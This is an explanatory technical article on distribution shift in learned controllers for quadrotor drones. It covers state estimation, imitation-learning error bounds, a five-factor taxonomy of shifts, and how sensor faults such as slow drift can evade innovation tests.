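# Types of distribution shift in learned control of drones and other cyber-physical systems

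## How a learned controller flies a drone, and what it assumes

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on a physical process in a continuous loop. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems* that both the computational and the physical parts define how such a system behaves. Drones, walking robots, driverless cars, heating systems in buildings and insulin pumps are all examples. Engineers have traditionally derived the control software for these machines from equations of motion, but increasingly they fit some of it to data. A learned controller, or policy, is a function that turns observations into actions and is fitted to data or simulated experience.

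A learned controller is reliable only under conditions like those it was trained in. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those the controller meets in use. A failing sensor, a heavier load, a gust of wind or a chipped propeller can cause such a shift for a drone. The drone's own actions can also lead it into situations missing from the training data.

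### Once round the control loop

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is the usual test machine in this field. It is mechanically simple and aerodynamically unstable. As ArduPilot's *What is a MultiCopter and How Does it Work?* explains, a multicopter cannot fly stably without an on-board computer. (ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot, the software that runs on that computer.)

The control loop starts with the sensors. Gyroscopes measure how fast the drone is rotating, and accelerometers measure the acceleration produced by its rotors and the air. A magnetometer gives the heading, a barometer the height and a satellite receiver the position. Many drones also have a camera. The sensor readings make up the observation, which differs from the state, the true condition of the drone and its surroundings. Readings are noisy and arrive late, and some drift as the sensor warms up.

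A state estimator combines the readings with a model of motion to work out the most likely state. The estimator in PX4, another widely used open-source autopilot, takes readings from the gyroscopes and accelerometers at least 100 times a second and needs a height measurement at least five times a second. It uses these and other sensors to estimate orientation, velocity, position, wind and the slowly changing errors in the sensors.

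The controller then compares the estimated state with the desired one and chooses an action, the command sent to the motors. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show the conventional design, a cascade of loops, each of which sets the target for the next one in:

- The position loop turns a position error into a desired velocity.
- The velocity loop turns a velocity error into a desired acceleration, which the software converts into a total thrust and a tilt.
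- The attitude loop turns an error in tilt or heading into a desired rate of rotation.
- The rate loop turns an error in rotation rate into a demand for torque, or turning force.

The last step divides the thrust and torque among the four motors. The velocity and rate loops are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which add multiples of the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

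The motors speed up or slow down after a short lag, the drone moves, and the sensors measure the result. The machine's dynamics are the rule by which the current state and action produce the next state. Every controller depends on an assumption about that rule, whether an engineer wrote the assumption down as an equation or it is implicit in the training data.

### How four rotors steer in six directions

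A rotor's thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed. Saviolo and Loianno (2023), in *Learning quadrotor dynamics for precise, safe, and agile flight control*, give the standard model. With rotor speeds u₁ to u₄, arm length l, and constants k for thrust and c for drag torque, it reads:

thrust = k (u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + u₄²)

roll torque = k l (u₁² + u₂² − u₃² − u₄²)

pitch torque = k l (−u₁² + u₂² + u₃² − u₄²)

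yaw torque = c (u₁² − u₂² + u₃² − u₄²)

Speeding up all four rotors makes the drone climb. Speeding up the two on one side and slowing the other two makes it roll towards the slower side, and doing the same between front and back makes it pitch. Yaw, the turn to left or right, comes from each rotor twisting the body against its own direction of spin. Diagonally opposite rotors spin the same way and neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions, so the twists cancel in a hover. Speeding up one diagonal pair and slowing the other leaves a net twist that turns the drone.

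The rotors can control only these four quantities, but a drone has six ways to move, since it can travel along three axes and rotate around each. It cannot push itself sideways directly, so it has to lean to point part of its thrust in the direction of travel. Conversely, every pitch or roll accelerates the drone horizontally, as a flight-mechanics lecture from TU Graz notes.

A drone that leans by an angle θ and holds its height accelerates sideways at g tan θ, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and needs 1/cos θ times its hovering thrust. At 30 degrees, it accelerates sideways at 5.7 m/s² and needs 15 per cent more thrust than when hovering. A controller that misjudges the available thrust will therefore lose height in a turn.

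The model works well near hover. Saviolo and Loianno note that it leaves out air flowing from one rotor into another and onto the body, vibration, the effect of nearby ground, and the loss of thrust as the battery drains. Its constants are also specific to one drone. A new propeller changes k, and a payload changes the mass and the resistance to rotation.

### How the state estimator works

Most drones estimate their state with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the state, compares the prediction with sensor readings, and corrects it. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes these steps for an early, now retired version of its filter that the current versions build on.

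Between satellite fixes, the filter predicts the drone's motion from the gyroscope and accelerometer. It adds up the gyroscope's rotation rates to get the orientation, uses the orientation to convert the accelerometer's readings into north, east and down, and corrects for gravity. It then sums acceleration into velocity and velocity into position. Small errors accumulate in these sums, so the prediction alone is usable for only a few seconds. The filter keeps a running estimate of the prediction's uncertainty as it grows.

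When a satellite reading arrives, the filter compares it with the predicted position. The difference between a sensor reading and the reading that the estimator predicted is the innovation. The filter then corrects its estimate by some fraction of the innovation, and the fraction depends on the relative uncertainty of the two. In one dimension:

new estimate = prediction + K × innovation, with K = P / (P + R)

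Here P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction's error, and R is the variance of the reading's error. If the standard deviation is 1 metre for the prediction's error and 2 metres for the satellite reading's, K is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and an innovation of 1.5 metres moves the estimate by 0.3 metres. The full filter updates about two dozen quantities together. It also uses the known correlations between their errors, so a position reading can correct a tilt angle or a gyroscope's bias.

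In a healthy drone, the innovations are small and scatter around zero. Both autopilots reject a reading whose innovation exceeds a set number of standard deviations. In the example above, the innovation has a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres, so a limit of three standard deviations, or about 6.6 metres, would reject a satellite position reading that suddenly jumped by 10 metres.

A large innovation means that the filter's prediction and the sensor's reading disagree, and either may be wrong. PX4's documentation describes a drone that climbs along a hillside at constant height above the ground. Its downward rangefinder correctly measures a constant distance while its accelerometers measure a climb. The filter may then discard a working sensor's readings because the ground is not flat.

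### Three places for learning

Learning can enter this loop in several places, and three are common.

One kind of learned controller is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Nearly all of this trial and error takes place in simulation because, as Saviolo and Loianno explain, the method needs a great many attempts and an unstable vehicle can crash during any of them. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) notes that such controllers have outflown expert human pilots in races, and that a well-optimized set-up can train a quadrotor policy within seconds.

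The policy usually replaces the outer loops of the cascade and leaves the innermost one in place. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the policy commands a thrust and three rotation rates 50 times a second, and a PID controller running 500 times a second tracks those rates. The racing policies were trained only in simulation and then flew real drones without further training. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) uses the same arrangement for a policy that works from camera images. Training such a policy builds in many assumptions about the drone. The paper's simulator reproduces one 210-gram drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 6.8, a calibrated resistance to rotation, particular motor and battery characteristics, and a 40-millisecond delay between command and response, and the reward reflects what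 works on that simulated drone.

A policy can also learn by imitation. An expert supplies the right action for each of many observations, and the policy learns to reproduce them, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. The expert may be a person, a conventional controller given more computing time than is available on a drone, or another policy. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), a teacher policy first learns by reinforcement in simulation, using a short list of exact quantities that no real drone could measure directly. A student policy then learns to choose the teacher's actions from camera images. Because the student must interpret the images as well as choose the action, its training images matter as much as its simulated physics.

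In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) replaced the whole cascade with one small network. They trained it to imitate 1,000 teacher policies, each trained on a different simulated quadrotor. The network sends commands directly to the motors, with no rate loop beneath it, and it flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. They did this because policies are usually trained for one machine and, they write, "are known to break down even under small differences", including those between simulation and reality.

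The most cautious option keeps the conventional controller and adds a learned correction to its model of the dynamics. *Deep Photonic Reservoir Computer Meets UAV Control* (2026) does this for vertical motion. The method reconstructs the net force on the drone from recorded flight data, then subtracts the thrust that the controller commanded. The difference is the residual force, the part that the standard model leaves out. A predictor learns to estimate this force from the drone's state and commands, and the controller adds a term to cancel it in advance.

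Such a correction supplies only the missing part of the model. It can be used in a cascade or in model predictive control, a method that repeatedly simulates the next moments of flight and picks the best sequence of commands. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) compares the two arrangements on the same hardware. Its corrected controller tracked a path as well as the predictive one with a twentieth of the computation. Unlike a policy that replaces the feedback loops, a correction leaves them in place to push the drone back towards its target if the learned term is wrong, though they must also overcome the error that term adds.

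### Two ways for the training data to mislead

All three methods fit a function to examples, and they share an assumption that *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states formally. Let X be the input and Y the right output. Training selects the function with the smallest average error over the recorded examples. With enough examples, this average approaches the average error in use, provided that the joint distribution P(X, Y) is the same in training and in use. The joint distribution is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), which output is right for a given input, and either factor can change.

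In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A drone trained on daytime images to land on a marked pad faces this shift at night. The images are darker and grainier than any in the training set, but the correct command for each view of the pad is the same. Training constrained the learned function only near the daytime images, so its output for other images may be arbitrary. The function may also have relied on a cue, such as the pad's shadow, that disappears after sunset.

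In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different output. For example, a 1-kilogram drone that has learned to hover with 9.8 newtons of thrust needs 11.8 newtons when a 200-gram parcel hangs beneath it. When the loaded drone is released, its sensor readings may be exactly the same as in training, showing it level, motionless and at the right height. If the policy still commands 9.8 newtons, the drone sinks with an initial acceleration of 1.6 m/s². More data from the unloaded drone would not help, because 9.8 newtons was correct for that drone.

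This distinction is less clear for a policy with memory. If its input includes the last second of flight as well as the present moment, the policy can detect that the drone is sinking under a thrust that used to hold it up. The loaded and unloaded drone then produce different inputs, and a policy trained on both can respond differently to each. The network of Eschmann and colleagues relies on this kind of memory.

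Sensor faults don't fit neatly into either covariate shift or concept shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, classify them as covariate shift, which seems right for a blurred camera. But one of their examples is a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where a reading of 30 stands for a different temperature and calls for a different response. By their own definition, that is a concept shift. A biased gyroscope on a drone also changes the correct response to a given reading. For a machine in a control loop, it is more useful to classify shifts by which component has changed, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

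### Why errors matter more in a loop

A controller's output changes the state of the machine, which changes the controller's next input, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. Lin and Lee (2025) therefore warn in *Monitor and Recover* that errors in learning-enabled cyber-physical systems can compound, with drastic physical consequences.

Even a small error grows quickly if nothing corrects it. A drone that leans one degree too far accelerates sideways at 0.17 m/s². Ignoring air resistance, it drifts 9 centimetres in one second and more than 2 metres in five. Rare errors also add up because the controller makes so many decisions. A policy that runs at 50 steps a second and errs badly once in a thousand steps does so about three times a minute, although the same error rate would be excellent in a photograph classifier.

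When a drone drifts, its sensors normally register the drift and the controller uses that feedback to tilt the drone the other way. This works for a learned controller as long as the drifted state resembles states in its training data. If it does not, the next action may be worse than the last and carry the drone further from the states the controller was trained on. The result is a covariate shift, even though the sensors, the drone and the weather have not changed.

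Imitation learning is particularly prone to this problem because a skilled expert seldom drifts far, so recordings of the expert's flights contain few examples of how to recover. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because training exposes the policy to the results of its own mistakes. Eschmann and colleagues also started their simulated flights from steep tilts and high speeds, and found that the later part of training mostly improved recovery from these conditions. But how well the learned recoveries work depends on the simulator's accuracy, and a simulator is least likely to be accurate in violent motion, where the effects missing from the simple rotor model are largest.

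Lin and Lee point out that many shifts do no harm because the system tolerates them, and that a controller that shuts down at every unfamiliar input creates its own danger. A quadrotor falls if its controller stops acting, so it can't stop safely the way a car often can by pulling over.

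## Classifying shifts by the part of the loop that changes

A drone that keeps drifting off course may have a biased gyroscope, a worn motor or a policy that never learned to recover from a steep tilt. The symptom is similar, but the remedy may be to recalibrate the gyroscope, replace the motor or collect more training data. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues separate such causes by splitting the probability of one pass round the control loop into five factors.

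### Five factors in one pass round the loop

In each step, the machine is in a state s, the sensors return an observation o, the controller issues an action a, the machine moves to a next state s′, and a reward r scores the result. The joint distribution p(s, o, a, s′, r) gives the probability of each combination. By the chain rule of probability, it equals a product of factors, one for each variable given those before it. Wibowo and colleagues simplify two of these factors. The next state depends on the present state and the action, whatever the sensors reported, and so does the reward, which may also depend on the next state. The result is:

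p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor describes a separate mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same:

- **Starting state, p(s).** This is a separate factor only at the start of a flight, because every later state results from the step before. It changes if a drone that always took off from a level pad in training now takes off from a rocking boat.
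- **Observation, p(o | s).** This is what the sensors report for a given true state. A gyroscope with a new bias reports a rotation when the drone is motionless, which is an observation shift.
- **Policy implementation, p(a | s, o).** This is how the trained policy produces commands on the actual hardware. If an engineer rounds a network's numbers to fit it onto a small flight computer, its commands can change without any retraining.
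- **Dynamics, p(s′ | s, a).** This is how the machine responds to a command. A parcel slung beneath the drone changes the response and causes a dynamics shift.
- **Reward, p(r | s, a, s′).** This is the score for the result. An operator who used to value speed may now want quiet flight. A policy that has finished training normally has no reward among its inputs, so the drone flies as before and simply does the new job less well.

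The action here is the command the controller sends, before the motors respond. A motor that delivers 10 per cent less thrust for the same command therefore changes the dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues likewise treat random noise added to a policy's commands as a dynamics shift.

Conditions can vary without a distribution shift. For example, if obstacles move by one cell at every step under a fixed rule, a shift occurs only when the rule changes. Similarly, gusts of wind are not a shift for a policy trained in gusts of the same strength, frequency and pattern.

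### When the change happens

The scheme also classifies shifts by timing. Wibowo and colleagues use the term OOD only for a change between training and use, such as a heavier battery fitted before the first flight. If the change happens during operation, as when a propeller chips while the drone is flying and still learning, they call it non-stationarity. Both can affect the same machine, as when a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator flies a real drone whose motors then wear out.

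For a policy that has stopped learning, a mid-flight change usually falls into both classes, since the new conditions differ from those earlier in the flight and from those in training. An engineer can use the drone's own log to compare its behaviour before and after a mid-flight change. If the change came before the first take-off, the log contains only the new behaviour, and the engineer has to compare it with the training data or a model.

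### Where everyday faults fit

Engineers more often talk about sensor failure, incomplete models, new environments and wear. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates several of these with an imaginary delivery drone. Its actuators slowly degrade until a learned dynamics model becomes dangerously inaccurate. Its vision system is trained on daytime images but used at night. When the drone carries a large payload, the wind affects it differently from day to day. The table sorts such cases by factor, onset and reversibility.

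| Everyday category | Example | Factor changed | Onset | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | A building blocks the satellite signal | Observation | Abrupt | Yes, when the signal returns |
| Sensor failure | A gyroscope's bias grows as it warms | Observation | Gradual | Usually, by recalibration |
| Incomplete model | The simulator omits airflow between rotors | Dynamics | Present from the first real flight | Yes, by improving the model and retraining |
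| New environment | Rain falls in front of a lidar | Observation | Either | Yes, when the rain stops |
| New environment | A steady wind blows | Dynamics | Either | Yes, when the wind drops |
| New environment | The drone takes off in an unfamiliar street | Starting state | Abrupt | Yes, by returning to familiar streets |
| Wear | A motor loses thrust with age | Dynamics | Gradual | Only by replacing the part |
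| Damage | A propeller chips | Dynamics | Abrupt | Only by replacing the part |

The everyday categories don't correspond one to one with the factors. For example, "new environment" covers three factors. Rain can disrupt a drone's lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Raindrops also reflect the pulses, so the lidar may report obstacles that don't exist or miss those behind the rain. Wind pushes the drone sideways while every sensor works properly. Filtering the lidar data may help in rain, but in wind the controller has to lean the drone against the push. An incomplete model and a worn motor belong to different everyday categories, yet both make the dynamics differ from those in training.

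The classification also depends on what counts as part of the state. Wibowo and colleagues included the whole scene in the state when they sorted existing driving and robot-arm tests. Weather that stays the same throughout a drive then belongs to the starting state, lighting that moves during a task belongs to the dynamics, and only a change to the camera itself, such as its position, belongs to observation. A dark street is therefore a different state. If the state includes only the machine's motion and the obstacles around it, darkness belongs to observation, because it changes the camera image but not the state.

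Both conventions are consistent, but "robust to observation shift" means something different under each, so anyone who claims that a controller is robust to one kind of shift should specify what the state included. The narrower state is more practical for finding faults because it groups rain with sensor problems and wind with motion problems, as in the table.

### How fast imitation errors compound

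A policy's own mistakes can also lead a drone into unfamiliar states. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the harm this can do in behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning in which the policy learns only from recordings of the expert.

Suppose that a flight lasts T steps and each step can cost at most 1, for example 1 for every step spent off course. In the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε. Until its first mistake, the policy has done what the expert would have done, so the drone is still in states like those in the recordings. The chance of a first mistake at some point in the flight is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake, the drone may be in a state that appears in no recording. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T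 of them. This gives:

extra cost of plain imitation ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

Doubling the length of the flight quadruples the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the cost does grow this fast in some problems.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, which is two seconds of flight at 50 steps a second, the bound is 100. The total cost over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so a 1% error rate on the expert's flights guarantees nothing. The error rate would have to fall to 0.0001 for the bound to drop to 1.

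Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), to slow this growth. The policy first learns from the expert's flights. It then flies by itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each state the policy visits. The developer adds these examples to the training set, retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. If the policy tends to drift left, the training set soon contains many examples of how to return from the left. The expert can also take over some steps in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

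The bound for DAgger comes from comparing flights in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step raises the cost only if it disagrees with the expert there. Let ε now be the average probability of a disagreement in the states that the policy itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Adding up the T steps gives:

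extra cost with DAgger ≤ uTε, plus a constant

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the main term is 1, compared with 100 for plain imitation.

That comparison depends on the expert being able to recover from a wrong action. In open air, the expert can correct a brief wrong tilt within a few steps, so u is small. The same tilt next to a wall may end the flight, so u can approach T and the advantage disappears. The two error rates also refer to different states. A policy may match the expert 99 per cent of the time on smooth expert flights but less often in the awkward states it reaches by itself, so DAgger's ε may be higher. The guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

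Finally, an expert has to supply the right actions for a drone that may already be in a dangerous state. This is easy for a program running in simulation but much harder for a human pilot, who would have to judge the correct stick movement without feeling the drone respond.

### When commands are continuous

Both bounds are based on the number of mistakes, which works well for a game controller with a few buttons, but a drone's thrust command can take any value in a range. If the expert commands 9.80 newtons and the policy commands 9.81, that counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's errors can be arbitrarily small while its error rate by this measure is 100 per cent, in which case the classical bounds provide no useful guarantee. For a drone, what matters is how large the errors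 are and whether the loop shrinks or enlarges them.

If each step adds 1 millimetre of error and multiplies the existing deviation by 1.05, the deviation after 100 steps is 1 mm × (1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1)/0.05, or about 2.6 metres. If each step multiplies the existing deviation by 0.95 instead, the deviation never exceeds 2 centimetres.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die away both without any control and under the expert's control. In the worst case, the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the error on the expert's data, where H is the number of steps, up to a ceiling that depends on the policy's smoothness. Their proof uses two possible machines, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. The recordings contain too little information to tell the machines apart, so a smooth policy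 that imitates the recordings well will destabilize one of the two.

This result covers every method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy without memory, even if the policy adds the same random noise in every state. If the machine may be unstable on its own, as a quadrotor is, more complicated policies don't help either. These are worst-case results, so they show that such machines exist but don't predict how a particular drone will behave. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works, with limited compounding, if the expert stabilizes the machine and the recordings cover a wide enough range of states.

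Adding random noise to the expert's commands during recording is one way to get that spread. The expert then has to correct many small deviations, and the recordings include those corrections. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent exponential growth in error without repeatedly querying the expert. With enough noise, the method matched more elaborate iterative methods on a simulated two-legged runner. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which can suffer when early policies perform badly. On a real drone, the noise has to be large enough to be informative and small enough for the expert to stay in control.

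Zhang and colleagues also analyse action chunking, in which a policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before using new sensor readings. If the machine damps disturbances by itself, less frequent feedback gives a faulty policy fewer chances to amplify them. Whether a drone does this depends on what its policy commands. If the policy sends target positions to a conventional cascade controller, the drone corrects its own deviations. If the policy commands rotation rates, a tilt error remains until a later command removes it, and the guarantee for chunking does not apply. The low-level controller's settings also matter, and *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the strength of its corrections changes the spread of a policy's errors.

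Measurements on robot arms suggest that natural damping is less common than the theory assumes. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to single actions in twelve simulated tasks and tracked the resulting deviations. In most states, the trend was too weak or uncertain to classify. In the others, deviations grew more often than they shrank while the arm carried out a fixed sequence of actions. Letting the policy choose again after every step rarely made growing deviations clearly shrink. Feedback from a learned policy therefore does not guarantee recovery unless the policy's training included deviations to recover from.

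Chunking may also work for reasons unrelated to damping. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with policies that choose one action at a time from a slightly old observation. The delayed policies did at least as well on 90 simulated arm tasks. The paper also reports that the human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from observations ten steps earlier, so part of chunking's benefit may come from imitating human reaction delays. That benefit may not carry over to a drone whose expert is a program with hardly any delay.

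DAgger's advantage extends to some systems with continuous actions. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026), which is about controlling ionized gas, proves that errors can grow exponentially under plain imitation, but grow at most polynomially over long periods if the policy also performs well on the states it reaches itself. The proof assumes that the policy's control field varies smoothly in space.

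### Does a change caused by the controller count as a shift?

Researchers disagree about whether to call this problem a distribution shift, but Sinha and colleagues do. In one of their examples, a delivery drone flies slowly and cautiously while it collects data on how others nearby behave around it. Engineers train a model on the data to predict this behaviour, and the drone then relies on the model to fly very aggressively. The new flying style leads to encounters unlike those in the data, and the model becomes dangerously inaccurate. A learned model of the drone's own dynamics can become inaccurate in the same way, because data from gentle flights contain little information about steep, fast turns. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone should avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

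Wibowo and colleagues define shift more narrowly, counting a change as a shift only if at least one of the mechanisms behind the five factors changes. If a policy visits new states only because it has learned to act differently, they treat this as a consequence of learning. They describe the gap between a fixed dataset and the states a policy visits as a data coverage problem, and leave its place in their framework to future work.

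The two sides disagree because they compare different things. Wibowo and colleagues compare the same policy under two sets of conditions, while Sinha and colleagues compare the training data with the data encountered in use, even if different policies produced them. In imitation learning, the expert produces the training data and the learned policy produces the data in use, so the drone's states can differ between the two while every mechanism stays the same.

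The narrower definition is more useful for deciding what to repair. If no mechanism has changed, the drone has no part to replace or sensor to recalibrate, and the remedy is more data or gentler flying. The broader definition helps more when deciding whether to rely on a learned controller at a given moment. The controller's output at an unfamiliar tilt may be wrong whether a gust or its own earlier command caused the tilt. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data would raise the same alarm in both cases.

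### Keeping a controller near its training data

A controller can avoid shifts that it causes itself, unlike those caused by wind or wear. A simple approach is to estimate how common each combination of state and action was in the training data, and to forbid actions that fall below some cutoff. But a common action can still lead to a state where every available action is rare in the data.

Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares this to a drone flying towards a tree. If it checks only the next step for a collision, it may carry straight on until it is too late to turn. Kang's solution, the Lyapunov density model, takes later steps into account. Let P(s, a) be the density of a state and action in the training data, and let f(s, a) be the next state. The model assigns each state and action a value G that satisfies:

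G(s, a) = max { −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) }

−log P is high when a combination is rare. The calculation starts with G = −log P and applies the equation repeatedly until G stops changing. On each pass, G rises if even the best next action leads somewhere rarer. The final value gives the lowest data density that the machine will have to pass through if it makes the best choices from then on.

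Suppose a hard turn has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where the best action has a density of only 0.01. A gentle turn has a density of 0.2 and lets the drone stay at 0.2 or above for the rest of the flight. A rule that requires only the present action to have a density of at least 0.1 would allow both turns. G is −log 0.01 for the hard turn and −log 0.2 for the gentle one, so requiring G to be at most −log 0.1 excludes only the hard turn.

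In Kang's tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, the hopper fell over when the cutoff was too low, because the controller exploited errors in its learned model, and stood still when the cutoff was too high. Similarly, a drone with an overly strict cutoff might hover safely but never reach its destination. With a suitable cutoff, the method improved on the one-step check in several simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and blood-glucose control.

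In practice, G must be learned from the training data, so it can also be wrong in unfamiliar states. Kang reports that a guarantee of staying near the data still holds despite such errors but weakens as they grow. The calculation also assumes the same dynamics as in training. If the drone picks up a parcel, its actions may no longer lead to the predicted states, and it may leave the familiar region even though every action met the constraint.

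## Sensor failure and degradation

A sensor fault is an observation shift. On most drones, it reaches the controller through the state estimator, which can hide the fault, delay its effects or spread the error to quantities that the faulty sensor doesn't measure.

Natural faults are hard to study because they are rare. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, note that it can take hundreds of flights to encounter one. Most earlier datasets relied on faults researchers injected into simulated data. Kabaoglu and Sariel instead collected 1,396 logs from real PX4 flights, totaling more than 52 hours. They describe three forms of error in the estimated state: gradual drift, sudden jumps and rapid jitter.

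### From a faulty reading to a faulty estimate

A constant offset is the easiest sensor fault for an estimator to correct. PX4's filter estimates the biases of the gyroscopes, accelerometers and magnetometer, and subtracts them from the readings. But it can do this only if the drone moves in a way that lets the filter distinguish the offset from a real change. For example, a magnetometer's bias is observable only while the drone rotates. If a policy reads a sensor directly instead of using the filter's output, its input includes the full offset.

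Slow drift is a sensor offset that keeps growing. A barometer's height reading drifts as the weather or the sensor's own temperature changes, and PX4 corrects for this by comparing the reading with the height from satellite navigation. Without a second height source, the filter's estimate drifts with the barometer, and the controller receives a height that is smooth and plausible but increasingly wrong.

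When a sensor becomes noisier, its readings are still right on average but scatter more widely. The filter weights each reading according to an assumed noise variance R, which an engineer usually sets in advance. If the real variance is larger than R, the filter overcorrects after every reading. The estimate jitters, and the controller may tilt the drone back and forth in response.

In a dropout, the readings stop and the filter continues with only the gyroscopes and accelerometers. The effect is delayed because small errors take time to accumulate. In a simulated blackout in *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (2026), a standard filter's position error reached about 3.2 metres. A filter that had learned to adjust its uncertainty settings kept the error to about 0.46 metres.

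A stuck sensor keeps sending the same value, so software that checks only whether data are arriving will miss it. A stuck barometer appears to work while the drone hovers, and the fault shows only when the drone climbs or descends.

Saturation occurs when the true value exceeds the sensor's range. Even brief accelerometer saturation causes a lasting error because the filter adds up acceleration to get velocity. An accelerometer that reads 2 g too low for 50 milliseconds leaves a velocity error of about 1 m/s. According to PX4's documentation, the most common cause of a diverging height estimate is vibration that exceeds the accelerometers' range or is too fast for them to sample properly.

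An error in one estimated quantity can also cause errors in others. In PX4's automatic setting, a magnetometer disturbed by a nearby electric current can corrupt the estimates of both heading and tilt. The filter uses tilt to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings, so a magnetometer error can lead to a position error. Another setting lets the magnetometer correct only the heading. This protects the tilt estimate from magnetometer errors, but leaves other tilt errors uncorrected if the drone has no position or velocity readings.

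People can also cause sensor errors deliberately, and Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, notes that they may shape the errors to resemble ordinary noise.

### Testing the innovation

The autopilots' limit on the innovation, counted in standard deviations, is a simple case of a more general test that can cover several readings at once. The test calculates a normalized score:

score = νᵀS⁻¹ν

Here ν is the list of innovations from one or more readings, and S is their expected covariance matrix. For a single reading, the score is ν²/S, where S is the prediction's variance P plus the reading's variance R.

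Suppose the filter predicts a height of 10.0 metres, the barometer reads 11.5 metres and S is 0.25 m². The innovation is 1.5 metres and the score is 1.5²/0.25 = 9.0, so the reading is three standard deviations from the prediction.

If the filter's model is correct and the errors follow a bell curve, the scores follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of each score for a given number of readings. *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI*, a US Air Force Academy course text, lists the resulting thresholds. The score exceeds 6.63 for only 1 per cent of healthy single readings, and 13.28 for only 1 per cent of healthy sets of four. The barometer reading scores 9.0, so it fails the 99 per cent test.

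One failed check is weak evidence of a broken sensor. At five readings a second, a check with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate discards a good reading every 20 seconds on average. A single rejection does little harm because the next reading arrives soon. If many readings in a row fail the check, PX4 may treat its estimate as wrong and reset it to match the sensor.

Averages show gradual degradation better than single scores. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends a moving average of the score for each sensor. If a healthy sensor's readings are scored one at a time, the average should be close to 1. In the barometer example, suppose P is 0.05 m² and R is 0.2 m². If the standard deviation of the sensor's noise doubles, its variance rises to 0.8 m², and the average score rises to at least 0.85/0.25, or 3.4. Few single readings would be extreme enough to prove a fault, but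 an average over a minute would show it clearly.

The textbook gives two remedies, depending on the fault. If a sensor becomes noisier, the filter can raise R for that sensor, which gives its readings less weight. If the sensor has an offset or a scaling error, the filter can estimate that error as an additional unknown.

### Why slow drift passes the test

A drifting sensor can pass this test indefinitely because the filter's prediction drifts along with it. With the same P and R, the filter corrects its estimate by K = 0.05/0.25, or 0.2 times the innovation. Suppose that the drone hovers while its barometer drifts upwards by 1 centimetre per reading. At first the estimate lags behind. The innovation grows until each correction equals the drift per reading:

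0.2 × innovation = 1 cm, so innovation = 5 cm

The drift then adds only 0.05²/0.25, or 0.01, to the score. After 100 readings, or 20 seconds, the barometer is wrong by 1 metre and the estimate by 96 centimetres, so a controller that holds the estimated height steady will have let the drone sink by nearly a metre. In this simple filter, the drift would have to reach about 26 centimetres per reading for the innovation it causes to cross the 99 per cent threshold by itself.

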